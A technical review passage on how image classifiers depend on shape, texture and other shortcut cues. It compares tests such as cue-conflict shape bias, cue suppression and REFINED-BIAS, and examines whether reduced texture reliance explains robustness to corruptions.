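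One cause of unwanted changes is the guidance that steers a diffusion model toward the requested attributes. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that this guidance normally strengthens every attribute equally, including those that should stay the same. They set a separate guidance strength for the attribute being changed, which reduced unwanted changes in both ordinary and medical images. Their method requires listing the relevant attributes and assuming which ones affect each other.

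### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

Training a classifier to ignore one shortcut can expose its reliance on another. Suppose a classifier answers "cow" when its score is above zero. The cow itself adds 2, grass adds 3 if present and subtracts 3 if missing, and a fence adds or subtracts 1.5 in the same way. A cow on sand beside a fence scores 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the classifier answers correctly. If edited images teach it to ignore fences, the score falls to −1 and the answer becomes wrong.

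The hardest case, a cow on sand without a fence, improves from −2.5 to −1 but is still misclassified. Breaking the link with grass first would have worked better, because the cow's weight of 2 exceeds the fence's 1.5. Alavi proves that, in this kind of model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy if the edits are correct, even when other groups get worse. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to rely on unknown ones.

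Automatic searches can find only shortcuts that their tools can represent. A dictionary without a direction for rail tracks would have missed that shortcut. Alavi proposes edits based on the classifier's mistakes. With fully generated edits, this method outperformed ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but it did worse than with exact edits. The training data alone also cannot show which cue is the shortcut. If every cow stands on grass, the images fit "cow" and "grass" equally well, so someone has to know which one the label means.

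## Measuring which visual cues a trained model uses

A classifier can become more accurate on altered images without changing which cues it uses. Researchers test whether training on stylized or generated images has made it rely less on texture by using images whose shape and texture indicate different classes, images with one cue removed, or images with only one cue. These tests sometimes give opposite results for the same network.

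### The conflict test

The best-known test comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who used style transfer to combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only pictures that four ImageNet networks classified correctly. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

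Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers converted each ImageNet label to one of these categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

The score is the shape bias. With $N_{\text{shape}}$ for the number of answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ for the number that match the texture, it is

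$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network names the shape's category for 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture's category for 450, and some other category for 600. Its shape bias is 150 / (150 + 450) = 25%. The 600 other answers do not affect the score.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 81%. A second group of people, told to ignore the textures, answered almost exactly like the first, and a third group, told to name the textures, still often named the shapes.

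The network with the 81% shape bias was the one Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylized images alone. Its accuracy on clean images is low, so developers are more likely to use a network trained on both ordinary and stylized images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a shape bias of only 36.6% for such a network in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Further training on ordinary images reduced it to 22.9%, about the same as with ordinary training.

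Geirhos and colleagues made the test images with the slower method of Gatys and colleagues to reduce the advantage of networks trained on AdaIN's output. This removes only part of the advantage, since both methods spread a texture from another image over the whole picture. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) warn in *The Shape of Events* that the test images are still similar to these networks' training images.

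A control experiment without style transfer partly answers this objection. Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouettes of objects with pictures of textures, and the network trained on stylized images again gave more shape answers than the ordinary one. But ordinary networks showed less texture bias on these images than on the style-transferred ones, so the score depends on how researchers combine conflicting shapes and textures in the test images.

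### Problems with the score and the images

A classifier that guesses at random has an expected shape bias of 50%, because it names the shape's category as often as the texture's. That is more than twice ResNet-50's score. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that recognizes 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise when a network gets worse at recognizing textures and no better at recognizing shapes.

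In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out another problem with the conflict images. The texture brings along colors and pieces of outline, as when a boat gets its texture from a picture of chairs. Kim and colleagues found further signs of this leakage. Across many networks, the classes whose textures were easy to recognize in the conflict images also tended to be easy to recognize from edges or silhouettes, which should not happen if the textures contained no shape.

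The two cues also differ in strength. In one image, a keyboard is hard to make out under elephant skin. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images, and the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The texture usually fills the background as well as the object, which Burgert and colleagues think favors texture in networks that add up evidence from all parts of an image. They also suspect that the response screen's icons, which showed object outlines, biased people toward shape.

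Kim and colleagues also object to restricting the labels. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, but the test allows only cats and dogs, its answer is counted as "cat". Their own results suggest that this restriction matters little for some networks. Allowing all labels changed the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 22.2% to 17.8%, and that of the network trained on ordinary and stylized images from 36.6% to 37.2%. But for a network with strong adversarial training against tiny pixel changes, shape bias rose from 73.8% to 90.3%.

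### Removing one cue at a time

A network that favors texture when texture and shape conflict may still classify images accurately without texture. Fur and outline both identify a cat, so a network that has learned both can still recognize the cat when one is removed. Burgert and colleagues therefore measure reliance on a cue by removing it and recording how much accuracy remains.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and changed each one in four ways:

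- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the patches.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outlines of parts, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose patches are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but keeps strong edges.
- To remove color, they converted the image to grayscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, again for a fifth of a second. They answered by clicking written category names instead of icons, and could also choose "not clear". The score is relative accuracy, which is the accuracy on changed images divided by the accuracy on the originals. A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% has a relative accuracy of 50%.

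| Tested on the same images | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

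*Relative accuracy in percent, from Burgert and colleagues.*

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias toward texture. Longer training with stronger augmentations more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture kept when local shape was disrupted, so this reliance comes largely from training. CLIP's results were the closest to those of people.

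These results are compatible with those of the conflict test, because an ordinary ResNet-50 can classify most conflict images by texture and still recognize most photographs when their texture is weak.

However, the filter removed less of the texture than shuffling removed of the shape. By the researchers' own measures of fine detail and edges, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while 6 by 6 shuffling left about 18% of the shape. Part of the gap between 80% and 28% must come from this difference. Stronger smoothing would not fix this, because it also damages outlines. A box blur, for instance, reduced texture to 19% but also reduced shape to 36%.

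Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that blurring leaves some texture and that shuffling leaves some shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the patches meet. To measure the effect of these edges, they copied the patch borders from shuffled images onto the unshuffled originals. With an 8 by 8 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training scored 54.0% on the originals with added borders and 6.9% on fully shuffled images. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91.1% and 34.7%. Shuffling clearly does more than add edges, but the edges alone can reduce an older network's accuracy by almost half. The borders also interrupt some real outlines, so this control does not completely separate the effect of the added edges from the other effects of shuffling.

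Two other choices affect the comparison with people. The researchers counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%, whereas people picked the best option. When the researchers counted the network's top answer instead, ResNet-50's figure without local shape rose from 28% to 36%, still far below people's 76%. They also selected most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the results may not hold for harder images.

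The choice of classes also matters, because texture appears to be more important when a network has to tell similar classes apart. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average relative accuracy was 62% with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape, and 88% of the classes still depended more on local shape than on texture.

### Separate scores for shape and texture

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues released a test called REFINED-BIAS, which shows only one cue at a time and scores shape and texture separately. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral.

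To make a shape image, researchers find the object with a segmentation program, blur its surface, and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearrange them. People then remove images that came out badly. Repeating the main analyses without removing these images gave similar results.

The network can answer with any ImageNet label, and the score depends on where it ranks the correct one. With $r_i$ for the rank of the correct label on image $i$ and $N$ for the number of images, the shape score is

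$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The texture score, Texture-Sens, uses the same formula on the texture images. If the correct label ranks first, second and hundredth on three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 33%, because it counts second and hundredth place as equally wrong.

People find these images much clearer than the conflict images. They correctly named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Kim and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the conflict images. Some of this advantage comes from the task, because people judging REFINED-BIAS images had to identify one cue in an image that contained little else, while people judging conflict images had to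 separate two cues in the same picture.

Kim and colleagues then tested 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The table shows seven of them.

| Training method | Conflict test: shape bias (%) | Shape-Sens | Texture-Sens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2 | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 36.6 | 0.725 | 0.514 |
| The same, then ImageNet alone | 22.9 | 0.680 | 0.537 |
| AugMix | 31.8 | 0.729 | 0.528 |
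| DeepAugment | 35.6 | 0.707 | 0.523 |
| Long training with Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment | 19.8 | 0.853 | 0.678 |
| Strong adversarial training | 73.8 | 0.429 | 0.503 |

*Results from Kim and colleagues; the conflict test uses the restricted labels.*

Training on stylized images raised the shape score from 0.563 to 0.725 and lowered the texture score slightly. After further training on ordinary photographs, the shape bias fell back to the ordinary network's level, but the shape score remained much higher. A developer who used only the conflict test would conclude that the benefit had disappeared.

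AugMix matched stylization on the shape score to within the margin of error, and DeepAugment came close. Style transfer is therefore not the only method that improves shape recognition.

The last two rows show that the ratio can be misleading. Adversarial training produced by far the highest shape bias in the table but the lowest shape score. Long training with mixed augmentations produced the lowest shape bias, but that network recognized both cues best. Across all 32 networks, higher ImageNet accuracy correlated with higher scores on both cues.

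To validate the new test, Kim and colleagues checked whether it gave the results they expected for each group of training methods. They calculated shape preference by dividing the shape score by the sum of both scores. Compared with ordinary training, this preference rose significantly for all four groups that should encourage the use of shape: shape-focused training (such as stylization), texture distortion, mixed augmentations, and contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. It did not change significantly for adversarial training, which they expected to favor neither cue. On the conflict test, shape preference instead rose significantly for adversarial training but not for shape-focused training.

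The conflict test may have failed because the shape-focused group was too small. It had only three networks, all with a higher shape bias than the ordinary one. The validation also depends on the choice of classes. When the researchers used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four groups showed a significant increase, but adversarial training showed a significant change.

They apply the same check to the suppression test and criticize it for failing. When they ran it, the test indicated a shift toward texture for shape-focused training and no significant shift for texture distortion or contrastive learning. They also argue that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for fine texture and still depend on a ratio between the cues.

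The first argument is fair, given how much texture the filter leaves. The second applies less well to the original study, which reports separately how much accuracy remains when each cue is removed. The failed check is also hard to interpret, because a network that uses shape better may lose more accuracy when shuffling destroys the shape. It may instead lose less if its training has made it tolerant of unusual images. Burgert and colleagues did not include any network trained on Stylized-ImageNet in their comparison, so their figures cannot settle the question.

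REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses of its own. Its shape images resemble line drawings, and a network trained on many strange-looking images may recognize drawings better without relying more on shape in photographs. Tolerance of strange images is not the whole explanation, though, because stylization and AugMix lowered scores on the texture images, which look strange too. The two scores also come from different classes, so they measure how well a network recognizes an hourglass by its contours and a strawberry by its surface, but not which cue it would use for a cat. Kim and colleagues add that the contours may not capture an object's full three-dimensional form and that the texture images may still contain traces of shape.

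### Whole shapes or local details

A network can ignore painted textures by relying on small details that survive stylization, such as an owl's eye. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks trained on stylized images have learned the arrangement of the whole object.

One test uses 2,400 ImageNet photographs, each grouped with two synthesized versions that keep its local patterns but scramble their arrangement. The task is to pick the odd one out of the three images. A network's choice is the image whose final-layer features differ most from those of the other two. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

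People chose the intact photograph in 85.5% of trials, and an ordinary ResNet-50 did so in 69.4%. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet chose it in only 52.6%, although it had the highest shape bias of the networks compared. Wen and colleagues conclude that this network's resistance to style changes comes mainly from local detail.

This is a useful warning against interpreting "shape bias" as attention to the whole object, and it fits the finding that ResNet-50 depends heavily on local shape. But the odd-one-out test doesn't require the network to classify anything. Two scrambled images could have different features for reasons unrelated to how the network classifies photographs, and a network could also encode the overall arrangement without using it to choose a label.

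### Which figures to report together

Results from Kihara and colleagues show why it is useful to run other tests alongside shape bias. They trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary and stylized images together, and its shape bias rose from 21.2% to 42.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, where texture and color are mostly absent, rose from 23.7% to 30.8%, which suggests that the network had become better at using shape. Accuracy on grayscale photographs hardly changed, at 62.5% compared with 62.4%, so there was little sign that the network relied less on color. Adversarial training raised the shape bias further, to 57.2%, but lowered accuracy on sketches to 21.3%.

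The conflict test can show whether a network trained on stylized images now ignores misleading texture. However, the test images resemble the training images, so a high score is weaker evidence than it would be for a network trained another way. Suppression shows how much accuracy depends on a cue in ordinary photographs, and developers can apply it to their own classes. Its evidence is also weaker when the training images include blur or missing patches, because they resemble the test images. REFINED-BIAS can show whether a higher shape bias comes from better shape recognition or only from worse texture recognition, but it is limited to the classes it covers.

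A study of a new training corruption should report at least these figures:

- clean accuracy
- the percentages of shape answers, texture answers and other answers on the conflict test, along with the shape bias
- Shape-Sens and Texture-Sens as two separate numbers
- accuracy before and after reducing texture, shuffling patches at two sizes and removing color, with a control that adds only the patch borders

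Researchers need the same figures for a network of the same design with ordinary training and for one trained with a rule-based method such as AugMix.

A higher shape score is not always desirable. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary network with one altered to rely more on shape, retraining only the last layer of each for every dataset. The altered network was 3.1 points better on sketches and 2.1 points better on silhouettes, but 26.5 points worse on dog breeds, which often differ in their coats. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images depended strongly on texture and those for most kinds of color medical images depended on color. In such cases, a network that uses texture or color less after training may be ignoring real evidence.

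None of these tests measures whether a model uses the background as a shortcut. That requires a separate test, such as Sauer and Geiger's comparison of matching and random backgrounds.

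## Testing whether reduced texture reliance explains the robustness

Training on stylized images makes a classifier more robust to corruptions and more likely to name the shape in a conflict image. Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying more on shape causes the robustness. Noise covers an object's surface with random specks, and frost or snow covers it with new patterns, but the outline usually stays visible. A classifier that recognizes outlines should therefore lose less accuracy than one that depends on textures such as fur or wood grain. The explanation is consistent with how people see, since they rely mainly on shape and cope well with corruptions. It is also consistent with the finding that stylized training improved robustness to most ImageNet-C corruptions, although the training images contained none of them.

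This explanation is still common. Siedel and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that stylization improves robustness by forcing a network to recognize shapes. *ODF-Net* (2026), a November paper on recognizing degraded images, repeats the idea.

The rival explanation is that stylization improves robustness because it is a strong and varied augmentation. A network trained on images of dogs with many different textures may learn features that remain useful under many kinds of change, whether or not those features describe shape. Greater use of shape would then be a by-product. If shape use is the cause, other methods that increase it should also improve robustness, whereas if variety is the cause, those methods should help only when they make the training images more varied.

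### Training on edges instead of paintings

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested these predictions in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* They trained a ResNet-18 on 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with about 25,800 training images. To teach shape without paintings, they ran an edge detector on every photograph and kept only a two-tone map of its edges, which has outlines but no texture. They compared six kinds of training images:

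- **Natural:** ordinary photographs.
- **Stylized:** photographs in the style of paintings, as in Stylized-ImageNet.
- **Edges:** the edge maps.
- **Stylized edges:** edge maps in the style of paintings.
- **Edges, then stylized:** edge maps in the first stage of training and stylized photographs in the second.
- **Blend:** an equal mixture of each stylized edge map and its original photograph.

The natural network trained for 100 passes through the data. The others trained for 75 passes on altered images, then 75 on altered and natural images together. All six reached a clean accuracy of about 87%, so clean accuracy cannot explain their different results on corrupted images. For the conflict test, Mummadi and colleagues used the 100 images whose shape and texture both belong to the 20 classes.

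| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 11 | 39 | 22.0 | 64.69 |
| Stylized | 34 | 2 | 94.4 | 77.64 |
| Edges | 46 | 15 | 75.4 | 62.01 |
| Stylized edges | 55 | 6 | 90.2 | 71.81 |
| Edges, then stylized | 62 | 5 | 92.5 | 71.55 |
| Blend | 22 | 13 | 62.9 | 78.96 |

*Counts and corruption accuracy from Mummadi and colleagues; the shape bias follows from the counts.*

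Training on edges quadrupled the number of shape answers and cut texture answers by more than half, but corruption accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The network trained on the blend had the highest corruption accuracy but gave fewer than half as many shape answers as the edge network. Both results are hard to explain if robustness comes from using shape.

Whether the edge or the stylized network is more shape-biased depends on the measure. Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge network as more shape-biased because it gave more shape answers (46 compared with 34). But as a share of shape and texture answers combined, the stylized network's shape answers are higher (94.4% compared with 75.4%), because it gave only two texture answers. Someone who prefers this ratio could argue that the stylized network was both more shape-biased and more robust, as the causal claim predicts.

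Across all six networks, however, neither measure is clearly related to robustness. The rank correlation with corruption accuracy is −0.14 for the number of shape answers and 0.26 for the shape bias, where 1 means that two measures put the networks in the same order, 0 that the orders are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed.

The number of texture answers correlates somewhat more strongly with robustness, at −0.54. The four networks trained with painting styles gave the fewest texture answers and were the most robust. But six networks are too few to distinguish even this correlation from chance. The blend and edge networks differ by 17 points in corruption accuracy but by only two texture answers.

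The comparison between edges and natural photographs is flawed because the two networks differ in more than their training images. The counts in Mummadi and colleagues' other tables indicate that only the edge network had style randomization, which replaces the feature means and standard deviations inside the classifier with random numbers when it trains on natural photographs. On a larger set of 400 conflict images, style randomization by itself raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 86 for the natural network and from 155 to 193 for the edge network.

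Shuffling parts of the image also showed greater reliance on shape after stylized and edge training. Mummadi and colleagues cut photographs into an 8 by 8 grid and shuffled the patches. Accuracy was 31.2% for natural training, 18.5% for stylized training and 11.2% for edge training, all with style randomization, which suggests that the edge network depended most on the arrangement of the patches.

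### The same test on other networks

Mummadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other networks:

| Network | Natural | Edges | Stylized | Edges, then stylized | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch normalization | 58 / 57.8 | 128 / 50.8 | 151 / 72.9 | 169 / 67.5 | 91 / 72.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 65 / 58.0 | 164 / 52.2 | 141 / 78.2 | 209 / 72.3 | 102 / 78.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55 / 62.7 | 167 / 60.2 | 154 / 80.3 | 219 / 77.7 | 118 / 79.0 |
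| MobileNetV2 | 90 / 56.5 | 160 / 56.0 | 189 / 72.2 | 212 / 69.0 | 138 / 70.0 |

*Shape answers out of 400 / corruption accuracy in percent, from Mummadi and colleagues.*

Edge training gave fewer shape answers than stylized training in two of the four networks. Compared with training on natural photographs, it greatly increased shape answers in all four, but corruption accuracy fell by 0.5 to 7 points. Training on edges and then on stylized photographs also gave more shape answers than training on stylized photographs alone, but lower corruption accuracy. The same happened with 200 classes, where shape answers rose from 273 to 337 out of 880 and corruption accuracy fell from 52.4% to 47.7%.

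Painting styles seem to matter more than edges. DenseNet-121 reached 65.0% corruption accuracy when trained on photographs blended with plain edge maps, compared with 62.7% for natural photographs and 79.0% for photographs blended with stylized edge maps. The styles also raised the number of shape answers from 69 to 118, so this comparison alone cannot separate the two explanations. But training on plain edge maps without photographs gave 167 shape answers and only 60.2% accuracy. Using other photographs as style images worked nearly as well as using paintings.

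One could object that networks trained on edge maps learn the wrong kind of shape. Noise breaks up thin lines and blur removes them, so a network that depends on them might fail on noisy or blurred images. Relying on an object's overall form might still improve robustness. If so, a narrower version of the causal claim would hold, but the number of shape answers would not measure the kind of shape use that matters for robustness.

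### Retuning only the normalization layers

Mummadi and colleagues also asked whether a network has to learn new features to become more robust or can make better use of those it has. A normalization layer first brings the values in each channel to a standard range. It then multiplies them by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$:

$$y = \gamma\,\hat{x} + \beta$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the standardized value and $y$ is the output. Changing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can make a channel more or less influential but cannot change the pattern the channel detects. The researchers took the network trained on natural photographs, froze all its weights except $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and retuned those on one type of altered image at a time.

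Retuning the network on a corruption raised its accuracy on that corruption from 61.3% to 82.7% for speckle noise, from 43.0% to 77.3% for Gaussian blur and from 66.6% to 81.0% for frost. These are not fair benchmark scores, because the network trained on the corruption used in the test, but they show that its filters already detected patterns that survive noise, blur and frost. Retuning the edge network the same way gave lower accuracy on all three, so learning from edges had not provided better features for these corruptions.

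Retuning on stylized images had a similar effect on the use of shape. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400 conflict images, and texture answers fell from 39 to 13 out of the 100 images with usable texture labels. An ordinary network evidently learns about shape but gives it little weight. However, Mummadi and colleagues retuned a separate copy of the network for each type of image, and they do not report whether the copy that gained shape answers also became more robust to corruptions. That result would have tested the causal claim more directly.

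### Ordinary augmentations that change texture use

Simple augmentations can also change how much a network relies on texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that random cropping increases this reliance. Random cropping trains a network on a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, which often cuts off the outline but keeps the texture. ResNet-50's shape bias was 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with center crops, and three other networks showed the same pattern. Burgert and colleagues mistakenly report the opposite effect in their summary of this work. Random crops also raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 70.7% to 76.6%, which helps explain why they are standard.

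Color distortion, blur and noise had the opposite effect on shape bias, and their effects added up. Hermann and colleagues added one change at a time to ResNet-50's training:

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Adding color distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Adding blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Adding noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
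| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Altering more of the images | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

*Figures in percent, from Hermann and colleagues; each row keeps the changes above it.*

The network became mainly shape-biased without any style transfer. Its accuracy on sketches also improved, but not in proportion to its shape bias. Color distortion produced two thirds of the largest gain on sketches while raising shape bias by only 6 points. The last two changes raised shape bias by another 13.5 points without improving accuracy on sketches. Color distortion may have helped simply because sketches lack the usual colors.

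### Comparing many networks

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, none of them with extra images. Clean accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with average accuracy on two sets of corrupted images (one of them ImageNet-C) and a set of naturally difficult photographs. It correlated moderately with accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylized images. This is some support for a link between shape bias and robustness to changes in artistic style, although the stylized test images resemble the training images of the networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

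Among adversarially trained networks, by contrast, results were best at a shape bias of around 50% and worse on either side. A study limited to mildly adversarially trained networks could therefore find that shape bias helps, while one limited to strongly trained networks could find that it hurts.

Shape bias does correlate with corruption robustness across networks of different designs. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, tested 43 classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and models trained on images with captions. The rank correlation between shape bias on the conflict test and the share of accuracy that survived corruption was 0.79. This is the best correlational evidence for the causal claim, but newer designs may be better at many things at once, which could explain both their robustness and their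 use of shape. When Gavrikov and Keuper kept the design fixed to avoid this problem, the correlation disappeared.

Heinert and colleagues also found a better predictor of robustness, a score that rises with a network's ability to use texture as well as shape. They made one version of each image with its texture smoothed away and another with its shape broken up by shuffling. The score is a network's average accuracy on the two versions divided by its accuracy on the originals. Its rank correlation with robustness was 0.95, compared with 0.89 for accuracy on the smoothed images alone. Robust classifiers thus tended to be good at using either cue when the other was missing.

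Two of their networks show that shape bias can be a poor predictor of robustness. ResNet-101 had a shape bias of 18.1%, and FLAVA, a model trained on images and text, had one of 53.0%, yet they kept 66.5% and 66.6% of their accuracy when the images were corrupted.

Shape seems to matter more in segmentation, where a network has to find object boundaries. In a test of 23 segmentation networks, Heinert and colleagues found that a shape-bias score predicted robustness better than the combined score for both cues. A causal explanation that is correct for segmentation might therefore not apply to classification.

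### Corruptions that damage shape

If the reasoning about outlines is right, using shape should help most against corruptions that leave outlines intact. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) compared individual corruptions in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained two ResNet-50s on 64 classes of animals and 64 classes of man-made objects. They replaced about half of one network's training images with edge maps or similar shape images, and about half of the other's with images with shuffled patches.

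| Corruption | Network trained for shape | Network trained for texture |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 23.4 |
| Snow | 39.5 | 28.3 |
| Fog | 54.6 | 43.6 |
| Defocus blur | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Zoom blur | 44.2 | 50.8 |
| Elastic stretching | 56.6 | 60.5 |
| Average of all 15 | 45.6 | 41.3 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Qiu and colleagues.*

The network trained for shape was clearly better in noise and bad weather. The one trained for texture was better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic stretching, all of which change outlines, though its lead on defocus blur was tiny. The causal claim predicts this pattern, which suggests that the best cue depends on what the corruption damages.

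Similarity between training and test images could produce the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues point out that blurred and stretched images are closer to the shuffled training images than to the edge maps. The comparison also leaves out ordinary training, so it does not show whether teaching shape improved on it.

A second experiment split AugMix's operations into those that change colors and those that move or distort the image. Color operations, which should encourage the use of shape, gave 58.1% accuracy on corrupted images, and spatial operations gave 55.4%. Using both gave the highest average accuracy, 61.5%. This fits the explanation based on variety, although a network that can use both shape and texture might also benefit from the wider mix.

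Whether shape or texture is the better cue also depends on the class. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on shape images alone or texture images alone. On corrupted man-made objects, the shape-trained networks reached 34% accuracy and the texture-trained networks 19%. On corrupted animals, the figures were 25% and 28%. Teaching a network to ignore texture therefore hurts accuracy more for classes such as cats and dogs, which have similar outlines but different coats.

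### Noise and artistic style give different results

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a separate ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, then measured each model's accuracy on 17 kinds of altered images. Five of these, including sketches, silhouettes and stylized photographs, changed the style, and the other 12 added noise, blur and similar distortions. As shape bias rose, accuracy on the style changes usually rose and accuracy on the distortions fell.

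The result for noise contradicts the claim that more shape bias means more robustness. The result for style is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conflict images are one of the five style tests. A network that gives more shape answers on them automatically scores higher on both shape bias and style. Golpayegani and colleagues also show the trends only as fitted curves, without reporting how strong they are.

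Their individual results do not show a clear split between shape and texture either. Moving the image up or down raised accuracy on the style group from 28.9% to 32.6% and on the noise group from 43.0% to 44.4%. A grid distortion, which stretches parts of the image, raised accuracy on the noise group to 48.7% but hardly helped on the style group. Each augmented training set was twice the size of the original, so some of the gains over ordinary training may come from extra training.

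### Tests since 2025 and methods without style transfer

Hamscher and colleagues' experiments on street scenes also separate shape use from style variety. Full stylization raised the shape score of their convolutional network by more than 30 percentage points, whether each image had one style or many. Yet only images with several styles made the network much more robust. The shape score was highest with four styles per image, while robustness was highest with 16. The variety of styles within an image evidently affected robustness in a way that the shape score did not capture.

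Hamscher and colleagues also trained networks on images with smoothed surfaces and sharp edges, which removes most texture without adding new styles. These networks had the highest shape scores, partly because the score includes accuracy on the same kind of smoothed image. Robustness improved only slightly for the convolutional network and moderately for the transformer. They still report that shape scores and robustness were correlated among the stylized networks. Stylizing more of an image increases both, so they could be correlated without one causing the other.

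Other researchers have tried to reduce texture reliance without changing the training images, which would be better evidence that this reduction causes the robustness. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) uses a form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to target features that respond to repetitive local patterns. Qiu and colleagues report that this improves performance on corrupted images. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) instead adds training penalties based on spatial frequency and feature similarity. According to *ODF-Net*, this also improves robustness to corruptions.

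The results of both methods are compatible with a weaker form of the claim that reduced texture reliance causes robustness, but neither method isolates the effect of using shape. Randomly switching off features adds variation, which could itself improve robustness, and a penalty on fine detail could protect against noise directly. A convincing test would have to show that the benefit disappears when a similar amount of random dropout or frequency filtering is applied without changing how much the classifier uses shape.

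### What remains possible, and how to test it

The edge experiments show that making a classifier use shape more is not enough to make it robust to corruptions. The blended images show that the most robust network need not be the one that uses shape most. Reduced reliance on texture could still be one of several causes of robustness. Every robust network in Mummadi and colleagues' main comparison gave far fewer texture answers than the ordinary one, and Qiu and colleagues found the expected advantage in noise and bad weather.

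Reliance on shape is a more plausible explanation for robustness when the artistic style changes. A line drawing has almost no natural texture, so a classifier has to recognize its contours. But being able to recognize shape is different from preferring shape over texture when the two conflict. In Kihara and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised shape bias but lowered accuracy on sketches. Training on stylized images also has a more direct advantage on ImageNet-R, since the paintings used as styles resemble some of the test images, as Qiu and colleagues note.

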